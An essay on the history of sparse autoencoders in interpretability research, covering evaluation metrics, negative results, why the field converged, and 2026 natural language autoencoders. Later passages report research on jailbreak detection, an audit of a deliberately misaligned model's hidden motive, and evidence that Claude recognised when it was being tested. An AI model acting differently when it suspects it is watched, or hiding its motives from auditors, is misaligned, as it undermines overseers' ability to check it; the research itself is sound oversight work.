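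Bricken and colleagues had first tried to train models without superposition, but gave up because the neurons still responded to several features. This happened even when they forced a model to use only one neuron at a time, which rules out superposition. Suppose four features are equally likely, each predicts a different next word, and the model's only neuron is either on or off. If the neuron fires for one feature, the model predicts the next word with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise chooses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always chooses between two words, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two features, so a polysemantic neuron isn't by itself evidence of superposition.

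The team also tried several classical dictionary-learning algorithms. They preferred the SAE because it could handle billions of examples, and because they worried that a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the model couldn't access. As a control, they trained an SAE on a copy of the model with its weights shuffled, and judged the resulting features by inspection rather than with a score. Many of the features responded to a single word or word fragment, and the team couldn't make much sense of the others.

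Nanda, whom Anthropic had invited to comment, reproduced the main result on another one-layer model. He released two trained SAEs, a tutorial and rough training code, so readers could try the method at once. He also found that more than half of his features were rarely active and nearly identical, and he couldn't work out what they represented. Anthropic's announcement for a wider audience, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, described the next main obstacle as "engineering rather than science". The paper itself, however, said the team was to some extent "wandering in the dark", because they had no systematic way to tell whether an SAE had found good features.

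People began teaching the method within months. In February 2024, Setpal built an introductory course of talks at Purdue University on two Anthropic papers, one of them *Towards Monosemanticity* (Setpal, 2024, *Introducing Mechanistic Interpretability*). Some evidence against the method appeared around the same time. In March, Robert Aizi reported that SAEs found only 9 of 180 expected features in Othello-GPT, a small model trained on the board game Othello. Another post that spring showed that SAEs learned combinations of features instead of the features themselves in toy models where the true features were known.

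On 21 May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. This answered the most obvious doubt about the earlier work, whether SAEs would work on a large model. Some features responded to the same idea in several languages and in images, though the SAEs were trained only on text. Forcing a feature to stay on also changed the model's behaviour. With a "sycophantic praise" feature set to five times its usual maximum, Claude congratulated a user on inventing the phrase "Stop and smell the roses".

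Templeton and colleagues reported that about 65% of their largest SAE's features never activated in a sample of ten million tokens (words or word fragments), leaving roughly 12 million that did. They thought the layer they studied might contain orders of magnitude more features than they had found. With current methods, finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training Claude had. They considered superposition a useful theory that "still isn't that tested".

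Two or three days later, Anthropic let the public talk for 24 hours to a version of the model with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model, when asked how to spend $10, recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, called the demonstration "absurdly fun and weird". Anthropic described the change as precise and surgical, and stressed that nobody had asked the model to play a part. But prompting it to do so was the obvious baseline, since a one-line instruction can also make a model talk about a bridge. Potts considers this the moment when the whole field committed to SAEs, and complains that Anthropic hadn't compared the method with prompting or with the best rival techniques.

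### Free dictionaries

Researchers outside the large companies needed SAEs they didn't have to train themselves. Joseph Bloom released a set for GPT-2 small early in 2024 and started SAELens, a free library for training and loading them. The website Neuronpedia lets people look up a feature and see the texts that activate it. That summer Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of hundreds of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models.

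Potts estimates that reproducing Gemma Scope would cost between $210,000 and $350,000. He starts from Google DeepMind's statement that the project used over 20% of the compute that trained GPT-3, or about 6.3 × 10²² operations. He assumes that a chip performs 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $1.20 to $2.00 an hour, so the work would take about 175,000 chip-hours. The estimate excludes the cost of running Gemma to produce the activations and of storing about 20 pebibytes of them. Potts adds that the chips may have run more slowly than he assumed, which would raise the cost.

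Few university groups could spend that much on one experiment, but any student could download the result. This resembles the cancer laboratory's practice of mailing free molecular probes to colleagues. Free downloads also gave SAEs an advantage unrelated to their accuracy, because a rival method without a free collection was much harder to try.

### How researchers scored SAEs

The training loss can't show whether an SAE has found the model's real features. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of quality but found none satisfactory. Templeton and colleagues tried a different sparsity penalty that improved their usual measures but made the features less interpretable, for reasons they couldn't identify. Researchers still needed a way to compare SAEs, and three numbers became customary.

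The simplest metric is the average number of features active at once, known as L0. It was below 300 for all three Claude SAEs. A low L0 means little on its own, because an SAE that never activates any features has an L0 of zero. Papers therefore usually plotted L0 against a measure of reconstruction quality, and a new variant counted as an improvement if it was sparser at the same reconstruction quality. Gated SAEs met this criterion when compared with standard SAEs trained with the same compute, on models with up to about seven billion parameters.

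The second number is an automated explanation score, adapted from a method that OpenAI researchers published for neurons in 2023. Some automation was unavoidable because nobody could review millions of features by hand. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description of it. A model then uses only the description to predict how active the feature will be on new passages, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

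The score depends on which passages are tested. OpenAI had mixed the passages that activated a neuron most with random ones. Bricken and colleagues objected that for a rarely active feature this mainly tests whether the predicting model can tell strong activity from none, so they sampled passages from the whole range of activity. A high score shows that a description predicts when a feature is active, but not that the model being studied uses the feature as the description suggests.

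"Loss recovered", the third number, measures how well the model works when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its real activations. The loss here is the model's error in predicting the next token. If L₀ is the original loss, L₁ the loss with the SAE inserted, and L₂ the loss after researchers replace the same activations with zeros, then

loss recovered = 1 − (L₁ − L₀) / (L₂ − L₀).

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 3.3 with the SAE. If replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss to 12, the SAE recovers 1 − 0.3/9, or 97%. If replacing them with their average raises the loss only to 6, the same SAE recovers 1 − 0.3/3, or 90%. The SAE damages the model equally in both cases, lowering its typical probability for the right token from about 5.0% to 3.7%. The first score is higher only because zeros are a worse baseline. Their loss of 12 is even higher than the loss of about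 10.8 from picking at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

Bricken and colleagues reported loss-recovered scores of 79% for their main SAE and 94.5% for their largest, and advised readers to take both "with a significant grain of salt". Their baseline zeroed the output of a single layer of neurons. Later researchers often applied the same formula to the residual stream, where zeroing erases everything the model has computed so far, which makes a high score much easier to get.

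People who used the formula knew this. When Google DeepMind's researchers presented gated SAEs on a forum, a commenter guessed that GPT-2 would "recover" 90% of GPT-4's loss by the same measure. Conmy, who developed the circuit finder ACDC and worked on gated SAEs, replied that he didn't think zeros were a great baseline either. He said the team used them mostly "for continuity's sake with Anthropic's prior work", and because an average is harder to explain, as one has to say what it is taken over. The team added the raw losses to their paper so that readers could use other baselines. Conmy's reply is unusually direct evidence that researchers kept a standard because it was already in use.

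Software reinforced it. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) warns readers not to confuse its own measure with SAELens's, which uses the zero baseline. SAELens had a similar problem with the share of variance that an SAE explains. The usual formula divides the total squared error by the total squared distance of the activations from their mean. One user noticed that SAELens divided first and then averaged the ratios, which gives more influence to activations near the mean. The user thought this version less principled and offered to help change it. Miller and colleagues had found the same ambiguity in the score for the indirect-object circuit.

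### What a small loss costs

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argued on LessWrong that even an honestly reported loss figure can mislead. As a model improves, each further reduction in loss takes more compute, so a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. He proposed asking how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model that performs as badly as the one with the SAE inserted. If each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 0.1 near a loss of 3, the rise from 3.0 to 3.3 in the invented example undoes three doublings. The model with an SAE that "recovers" 97% then performs only as well as one trained with an eighth of the compute.

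The best real figure Bushnaq knew of was about 10%, for OpenAI's SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. He guessed that most SAEs scored between 1% and 10%, or worse, and that inserting them at several layers at once would probably do more damage. He noted that perfect reconstruction would prove little, because a network's own neurons reconstruct its activations perfectly.

Those who replied mostly accepted the criticism. One researcher agreed that zero baselines give misleadingly big numbers and suggested judging SAEs on both compute and how well people can explain their features. Another thought SAEs could be useful despite the damage, and wanted to test them on practical tasks. The measure also has a practical drawback, because estimating the equivalent compute requires losses from a series of smaller models trained in the same way. Conmy had made this point in the earlier discussion,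 where he called the measure a useful but compute-intensive alternative to loss recovered.

Bushnaq seems to have been right about the scale of the damage, and OpenAI had reported the 10% figure itself. But his measure doesn't show which abilities the model lost. An SAE could miss thousands of rare features and still capture the few that a researcher needs, which is why the suggestion about practical tasks was good.

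### Why the field converged

Potts objected to the convergence while it was happening. On 5 August 2024 he posted that it seemed premature, since there was "currently no record of empirical successes" to justify neglecting other options. He now attributes the convergence partly to the rationalist culture of LessWrong, which allows strong prior beliefs based on mathematical elegance. He thinks even that culture should have produced a variety of methods, because the mathematical case for SAEs was shaky. He also observes that most negative evaluations carried little weight until influential SAE researchers made similar criticisms. Potts works on rival causal methods and co-wrote the reply to Makelov and colleagues about patching, so he has a stake in the dispute, but the date of his post shows that his original objection wasn't made with hindsight.

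Sharkey describes the same period as ordinary science. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), he argues that the field inherited its paradigm from neuroscience, and he divides its history into waves. During the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers earned credit just by showing that networks contained interpretable structure. Polysemantic neurons then caused a crisis. The second wave began in 2022, when *Toy Models of Superposition* set out a likely cause of polysemanticity and researchers took up sparse dictionary learning, which neuroscientists had used since the 1990s. On this account, researchers applied an established method to a problem they already recognised. Sharkey, who helped introduce SAEs, has a stake too, though he lists many problems the second wave has failed to solve.

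Sharkey's account explains why SAEs were sensible to try, but a long history in neuroscience is only modest evidence that they would work. Sharkey himself says that computational neuroscience hasn't made a huge amount of progress.

SAE researchers gave more specific reasons for using the method. Cunningham and colleagues called it scalable and unsupervised, and Templeton and colleagues developed both points. A probe needs labelled examples for each concept, whereas an SAE is trained once and yields millions of features. An SAE also doesn't require researchers to guess which features a model uses, so it can find ones nobody thought to look for. Researchers studying Othello-GPT, for example, had first looked for features meaning "black" and "white", but the model turned out to track "my piece" and "the other player's piece".

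Potts doubts that SAEs are as free of human guidance as this suggests. Researchers adjust the training until the features look right, and can choose the training text with a task in mind. When a concept is missing from an SAE, they have to train another SAE to find out whether the model lacks the concept or the first SAE missed it. He also argues that thousands or even millions of tiny supervised models would cost less than one large SAE. This objection is strong when researchers know what they are looking for, but weaker for concepts they haven't thought of, where the case for SAEs was always best.

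By August 2024, several groups had shown that SAE features were easier to interpret than neurons, and Anthropic had shown that the method worked on a large model. Laboratories ran their own trials and published many of the results, including discouraging ones, so this wasn't a simple information cascade. But most of those trials compared SAEs with neurons or with earlier SAEs. Comparisons with other methods for the same job were rare and small. Templeton and colleagues made one in a few case studies, using directions calculated from the same few examples that had led them to each feature. They couldn't interpret those directions, and most of them failed to steer the model as expected. They cautioned that this didn't show that such methods were useless in general, and that it remained to be seen whether SAEs had a compelling advantage in practice. By January 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Can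 Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) introduced SAEs as a popular tool with a routine string of four citations, although its own results were among the first of several serious setbacks for the method.

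## The negative results of 2025 and the variety of methods

In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested SAEs in much the same way that Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps in 2018. They replaced language models' weights with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and checked whether the usual quality scores fell. In many settings the scores hardly changed. They later retitled the paper *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which narrowed the claim to the scores rather than SAEs themselves.

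They used models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For the automated explanation score, a language model read a description of each feature and judged which of the marked words in new passages had actually activated it. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control in which every occurrence of a word got a fresh random vector scored close to chance, so the score does measure something, probably mainly whether a feature follows particular words. Even a random network preserves information about which words it received, as Zhang and Bowman had found with probes. Features from random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, and a description like "the word Tuesday" is easy to write and check. In trained networks, the features in later layers were less tied to single tokens, but the average score did not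 reflect that.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues could distinguish their one-layer model from a randomised copy. Heap and colleagues also saw a clearer difference between trained and randomised networks in their smallest models, but it shrank as the models grew, so the 2023 control was a poor guide to large ones. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from a trained network.

Two months later, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) reported problems with the other commonly used scores in *SAEBench*. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. Better reconstruction at the same sparsity, the usual sign of progress, didn't reliably lead to better scores on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow concepts together, were slightly worse at reconstruction but much better at separating concepts.

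One of the faults they measured is feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE can activate one feature instead of two by having "pig" represent both and keeping "mammal" off whenever a pig appears. A feature that seems to detect words starting with S may then activate on 95% of them and miss the rest for no visible reason. Larger dictionaries generally improved reconstruction and explanation scores, but they made absorption worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka. A researcher who relied on the usual scores would therefore have chosen the larger dictionary.

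*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. Sharkey and colleagues had recovered almost all the features in their own artificial data in 2022, so that early success probably depended heavily on the data being simple.

### Steering and detection

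Bad scores would matter less if SAEs were good at practical tasks. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested the two demonstrated in Golden Gate Claude, recognising a concept and making a model talk about it. They took their concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope's SAE features, 500 for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. For each concept they built 144 training examples, half of which expressed it. The SAE didn't need these examples, because each concept was already matched to a feature. The simplest alternative, difference in means, takes the average activation on passages with the concept and subtracts the average on passages without it.

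The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above one without it. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero.

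| Method | Detection (chance = 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (trains a small addition to the weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (the team's own method) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
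| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

A word-counting method detected concepts far better than SAE features chosen by their labels. But when Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose the feature instead, the SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So the SAE usually contained a decent feature for the concept, and much of the failure came from the labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that the automatic labels tend to describe single words and miss abstract concepts. However, choosing features this way did not improve steering.

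Other methods besides SAEs also steered poorly. A linear probe was almost the best detector but steered worse than the SAE, and only ReFT-r1 came close to fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues had an interest in the comparison because several of them work on causal methods that compete with SAEs, but they released the data and the trained directions so that others could check the results.

### Probing when data are scarce, noisy or unfamiliar

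If SAE features match a model's real concepts, a classifier built on a few of them should need less data and be more robust to misleading data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, such as whether a headline had run on the front page. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on only those features.

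Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps whichever does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. The practitioner starts with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network. The researchers then added SAE probes to the options and measured whether the final result improved. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result got slightly worse. An extra option can do harm because a weaker method sometimes scores best on the validation data by chance.

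To test SAE probes under harder conditions, the team cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half the labels. The probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. The team also changed the test data in eight tasks, for instance by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters, and there the probes often did worse than logistic regression.

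In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results for SAEs", and that each time the advantage disappeared once they had looked hard for a strong baseline. Their first post on the subject had been more favourable to SAEs, which they say they really wanted to win.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind posted a similar result on a safety task, detecting harmful intent in requests to a chatbot. Some requests were disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The team trained on some jailbreaks and tested on others. They added harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous text in capitals.

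An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features classified familiar prompts almost perfectly but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. The SAEs also seem to have lost useful information, since a linear probe trained on their reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

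SAEs did help the team in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, an SAE feature for question marks separated the classes very well because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team fixed this before the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited too.

Smith and colleagues gave several possible reasons for the failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. Their SAEs may also have missed the relevant concepts. They concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability, that the field had probably over-invested in them, and that their team would give basic SAE research a lower priority.

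### Replies, and the case for discovery

The most direct reply to AxBench is *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026), which they call a partial rebuttal. They blamed AxBench's negative results on the feature labels, as Wu and colleagues had partly done. They took their labels from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball", instead of asking a language model to describe each feature. For each tag, they looked for features that were often active in posts with that tag and seldom active in others. They dropped rare tags, as well as features that had little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

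SAE steering with these labels improved greatly on 0.165 and came close to the LoRA score in AxBench, though it stayed below prompting. But Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the original paper, which used different and often more awkward concepts. Prompting scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, and LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen also selected the features that fitted best, whereas Wu and colleagues drew a sample. The result therefore shows that some SAE features steer well and that researchers can find them with labelled data, which is a weaker claim than the paper's full title makes. Using labelled data also gives up one of the main attractions of SAEs, that nobody has to label anything in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

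Peng, Movva and colleagues defend SAEs on other grounds in *Position* (2026), arguing that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. This fits the record fairly well, since AxBench and both probing studies begin with a named concept, and the question-mark feature is a small example of discovery. Smith and colleagues also still recommend SAEs for investigating mysterious failures in a model.

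However, SAEs also need to be compared with baselines when they are used for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws in datasets without an SAE, by looking at the ordinary text that most activated a linear probe. Smith and colleagues thought this would probably have worked for them too, though they weren't sure they would have noticed the question marks with only linear probes. A fair test would give one group an SAE and another group simpler tools, have both study the same unfamiliar model or dataset, and count what each group finds.

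### Who was heard

Potts, who co-wrote AxBench, doesn't think the quality of the evidence explains why negative results carried so little weight until insiders agreed with them, or why attitudes then shifted so abruptly.

The dates only partly support him. When Potts complained in August 2024 that SAEs had no record of success, they had little record of failure either. In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies in which SAEs had failed on a practical task. In September 2024, Maheep Chaudhary and Atticus Geiger had found SAE features worse than neurons at separating facts about places. The next month, Eoin Farrell and colleagues had found them worse than existing methods at removing dangerous biological knowledge. AxBench and the random-transformer result followed in January 2025, only about two months before Google DeepMind's post, so there was little time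 for anyone to ignore outsiders' results from that year.

Smith and colleagues also wrote that their own probing result was disheartening but not enough to justify a change of direction, and named three other studies that had helped persuade them. One was AxBench, so insiders did listen to outsiders. Members of the DeepMind team had co-written the other two, the Farrell and Kantamneni papers. Smith and colleagues did not name Chaudhary and Geiger's paper, which had no co-authors from the team. That is consistent with Potts's view, but one omission from a short list of examples is weak evidence.

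Readers also have a good reason to give insiders more weight. A critic who reports that SAEs failed may have trained them badly or picked an unsuitable task. Rajamanoharan and Conmy had helped to invent two of the leading SAE designs, and their team had released Gemma Scope, so few people could have given the method a better chance. They also had the most to lose from a negative result. For these reasons, even a reader who ignored their reputations should have given DeepMind's post more weight than an equally careful post by a rival.

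The simpler explanation, that evidence had accumulated, therefore accounts for most of the timing. Potts may still be right about the size of the reaction. Bikhchandani and colleagues expect people who cannot check the evidence themselves to follow well-informed leaders, whether in adopting a method or abandoning it. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing which results researchers had read before they changed their plans.

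In March 2025, opinions about SAEs changed more than research practice did. Researchers continued to publish on SAEs throughout the year, no doubt partly because they had started the projects earlier, and papers in 2026 still introduce them as a core tool.

### Simple methods first

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, turned the lesson into a programme. It describes a move away from complete reverse engineering and towards problems that matter for making advanced AI safe. It recommends that researchers choose a proxy task, which can be measured today and stands in for the eventual goal, and judge their progress by results on it. They should begin with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and design new ones only when those fail. Google DeepMind calls this "method minimalism". The programme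 allows curiosity-driven projects, but with a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check the findings.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a case in which Anthropic researchers were studying whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested. Simple steering of the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. AxBench found steering much worse than prompting, but prompting may work poorly when the aim is to change what a model believes about its own situation. Which simple method works depends on the task, so the rule to try several is more useful than any fixed ranking.

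Critics worry about what such a filter removes. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability has overhead that competing methods don't, so the work that survives is whatever beat the baseline, whether or not it produced any understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs by starting from their uses, citing Newton and Darwin. The work on curve detectors in *Zoom In* would have been hard to justify with a proxy task, since it explained part of a network without improving on any tool. The time-limited exploratory projects partly address this concern, but only for questions that a researcher can test practically within the time limit.

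It is too early to call the whole programme a norm. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* gave pragmatic interpretability its own category, with three papers, though the programme was announced only that December. The narrower habit of testing against simple baselines has spread further. Jørgensen and Hansen compared their SAEs with prompting even though they expected prompting to do better, and the maintainers of SAEBench added a test based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. Published reviews would be stronger evidence if they showed reviewers asking for missing prompting or linear-probe baselines.

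### Counting methods

Few people have measured how concentrated the field is on particular methods. The same 2025 survey sorts interpretability papers by hand into 14 categories on its page *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, with 202 entries in total. Sparse coding, which includes SAEs, is the largest category with 44 entries, or 22%. Reverse engineering has 33, activation engineering has 15, and causal abstraction, the approach that Geiger and Potts work on, has only 3.

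A standard measure of how varied such a list is is the probability that two entries drawn at random fall into the same category. Here that probability, the sum of the squared shares, is about 11%, the same as for an even split among nine categories. By this measure the field is fairly varied and doesn't seem to have been limited to SAEs.

But "Lie and deception detectors" and "Monitoring concepts" are aims, not methods, and a paper in either category could use an SAE or a linear probe. The survey's compilers admit that the section isn't conceptually clean. They also chose papers for relevance to AI safety, so the list leaves out much of the academic work on language models that Mosbach and colleagues counted. A paper that cost a few hundred dollars counts as much as one that cost several hundred thousand. One year's figures can't show whether the share of SAEs was rising or falling.

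Larger counts exist, but they measure other things. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. They didn't sort the papers by method, and they excluded preprints, so they would miss many of the posts that shaped interpretability.

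*What holds AI safety together?* maps the researchers who wrote 200 safety papers. Over 95% of them belong to a single connected network, linked largely by people who have worked at more than one kind of institution, while the big laboratories mostly collaborate internally. Readers objected that 200 hand-picked papers were too few, and one pointed out that the MATS mentoring programme alone had contributed to about 185.

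A better count would use Roytburg and Miller's filter, include forum and laboratory posts, and record every method that each paper *uses*, along with its baselines, year by year. Those figures could show whether SAEs displaced other methods in 2024 or were added to them, which the survey doesn't show.

### Concentration and variety

The negative results are a good argument for concentration. Wu and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues, and Jørgensen and Hansen all used Gemma Scope, and so did the DeepMind team that had made it. None of the outside groups had to train its own SAEs, so nobody could dismiss the results by saying that the critics had trained theirs badly. The free downloads that spread the method also made it easy to test. If ten groups had each used a different technique on a different model, it would have taken much longer to learn that any of those techniques performed worse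 than a linear probe.

Concentrating on one method also lets researchers study its faults closely enough to fix them. Researchers identified feature absorption in 2024, and others then designed Matryoshka SAEs, which showed less of it. SAEBench could compare these with earlier SAEs because it ran the same tests on both.

The same sharing makes errors hard to see, because a weakness peculiar to Gemma Scope would appear in all these studies and look like a weakness of SAEs in general. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced that risk by repeating their main results on a Llama model with SAEs from another group.

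SAEBench has had a similar problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) called it the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures. Chanin, who had co-written SAEBench, scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. In one common setting, a measure called targeted probe perturbation averaged 0.094, but two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 to be reliably distinguished by a single run of each. In another setting, scores on both faulty measures fell during training, so a barely trained SAE scored higher than a finished one.

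These were the two measures that Karvonen and colleagues had invented for the benchmark. Matryoshka SAEs had come out best on both of them and on three others. Those three still favour that design, so the conclusion may well survive. The most reliable measure was a probing test added later, which used 113 datasets where the original probing test used five. Even that test had difficulty separating close variants of the same design, and most SAE papers compare such variants.

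Potts argues that a field without benchmarks follows fashion, because popular groups get attention whatever they do, while everyone else has to justify every assumption. With benchmarks, people will consider an unfamiliar idea if it scores well. On this view, researchers should use the same tests but different methods. Chanin's audit suggests that they should also vary the tests a little.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman gave the best-known formal argument for variety in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) and *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In his models, scientists choose between an old method whose success rate they know and a new one whose rate they don't. Each scientist uses whichever method currently seems better and shares the results with certain colleagues. They learn about the new method only while somebody is using it.

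Suppose the old method solves half of all problems and the new one solves 55%. Ten laboratories each try the new method on ten problems and give it up if it solves fewer than half. If they pool all 100 results, there is about a 13% chance that the total falls below 50. All ten then abandon the better method and produce no further evidence that could correct the mistake. If each laboratory sees only its own results, each has about a 26% chance of giving up, but the chance that all ten do is less than one in 500,000. At least one laboratory will almost certainly keep using the new method, though several may use the worse one in the meantime.

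This complicates the lesson from information cascades that publishing test results is better than letting people copy each other's choices. Publication helps as long as somebody continues to run tests. Zollman found that communities with fewer connections settled on the better method more often but took longer. Stubborn initial beliefs had a similar benefit, because stubborn people keep trying a method after bad results. A community with both few connections and very stubborn members might not agree for a very long time.

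He gives the example of stomach ulcers. A 1954 study of more than a thousand patients wrongly concluded that their stomachs contained no bacteria, and doctors largely dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. Interpretability researchers can also abandon a method too quickly, just as they can adopt one too quickly. If everyone had stopped working on SAEs in March 2025, nobody would have found out how much steering improves with better labels.

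Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that Zollman's effect is strongest when learning is hard because there are few scientists, little data and a small difference between the options. With larger differences or more data, communities do about as well or better when everyone shares everything. Choosing between two similar SAE designs is hard because the benchmark can barely separate them and few groups can afford large experiments, so it would be unwise for the whole field to settle on one. Choosing between a labelled SAE feature and a linear probe for detecting a known concept is much easier. The SAE feature scores 0.695 and the probe 0.940 over hundreds of concepts, so researchers lose little by agreeing on the probe.

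## New methods and the return to single neurons in 2026

Subhash Kantamneni, lead author of the 2025 study that found little use for SAE probes, later helped lead an Anthropic project to describe activations in plain English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the method on 7 May. An SAE produces features that someone still has to name, whereas a natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes the description itself.

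### From activation to English and back

An NLA contains two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation of it. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and produces its own version of the activation, ĥ. Training rewards the verbalizer for explanations that let the reconstructor recover h. The team measures success as

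fraction of variance explained = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where E is an average over many activations and h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Each reads a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through its model.

The formula doesn't require readable English, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To keep the explanations readable, the team first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Later training penalised the verbalizer for drifting from the style of those summaries. When the team paraphrased the finished explanations or translated them into French, the score fell only slightly, so a private code seems unlikely.

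The most convincing evidence came from cases that the team could check in another way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the team to suspect faulty training data. They found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. In another test, Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to Claude's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

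Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for a wider audience, also reports a contest in which an automated auditor looked for the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools.

The explanations also contain made-up details. One explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred over several neighbouring words. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved, so better reconstruction doesn't mean more truthful explanations. They also tested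 whether explanations revealed known facts, such as a user's occupation, and found that the explanations got better at this with training. They acknowledged that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all of these tests.

Auditors most want to know what a model believes, but claims about beliefs are harder to check than claims about a text, which can be checked by reading it. According to Anthropic, NLA explanations indicated that Claude knew it was being tested on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. These rates also changed as expected when the team made the prompts more realistic or steered the model towards or away from suspicion. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that an activation that only tracked artificial prompts or benchmark formatting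 would have behaved in the same way. Their objection seems right, because the experiments show that something in Claude's activations distinguishes tests from real use, but don't show that it is a belief.

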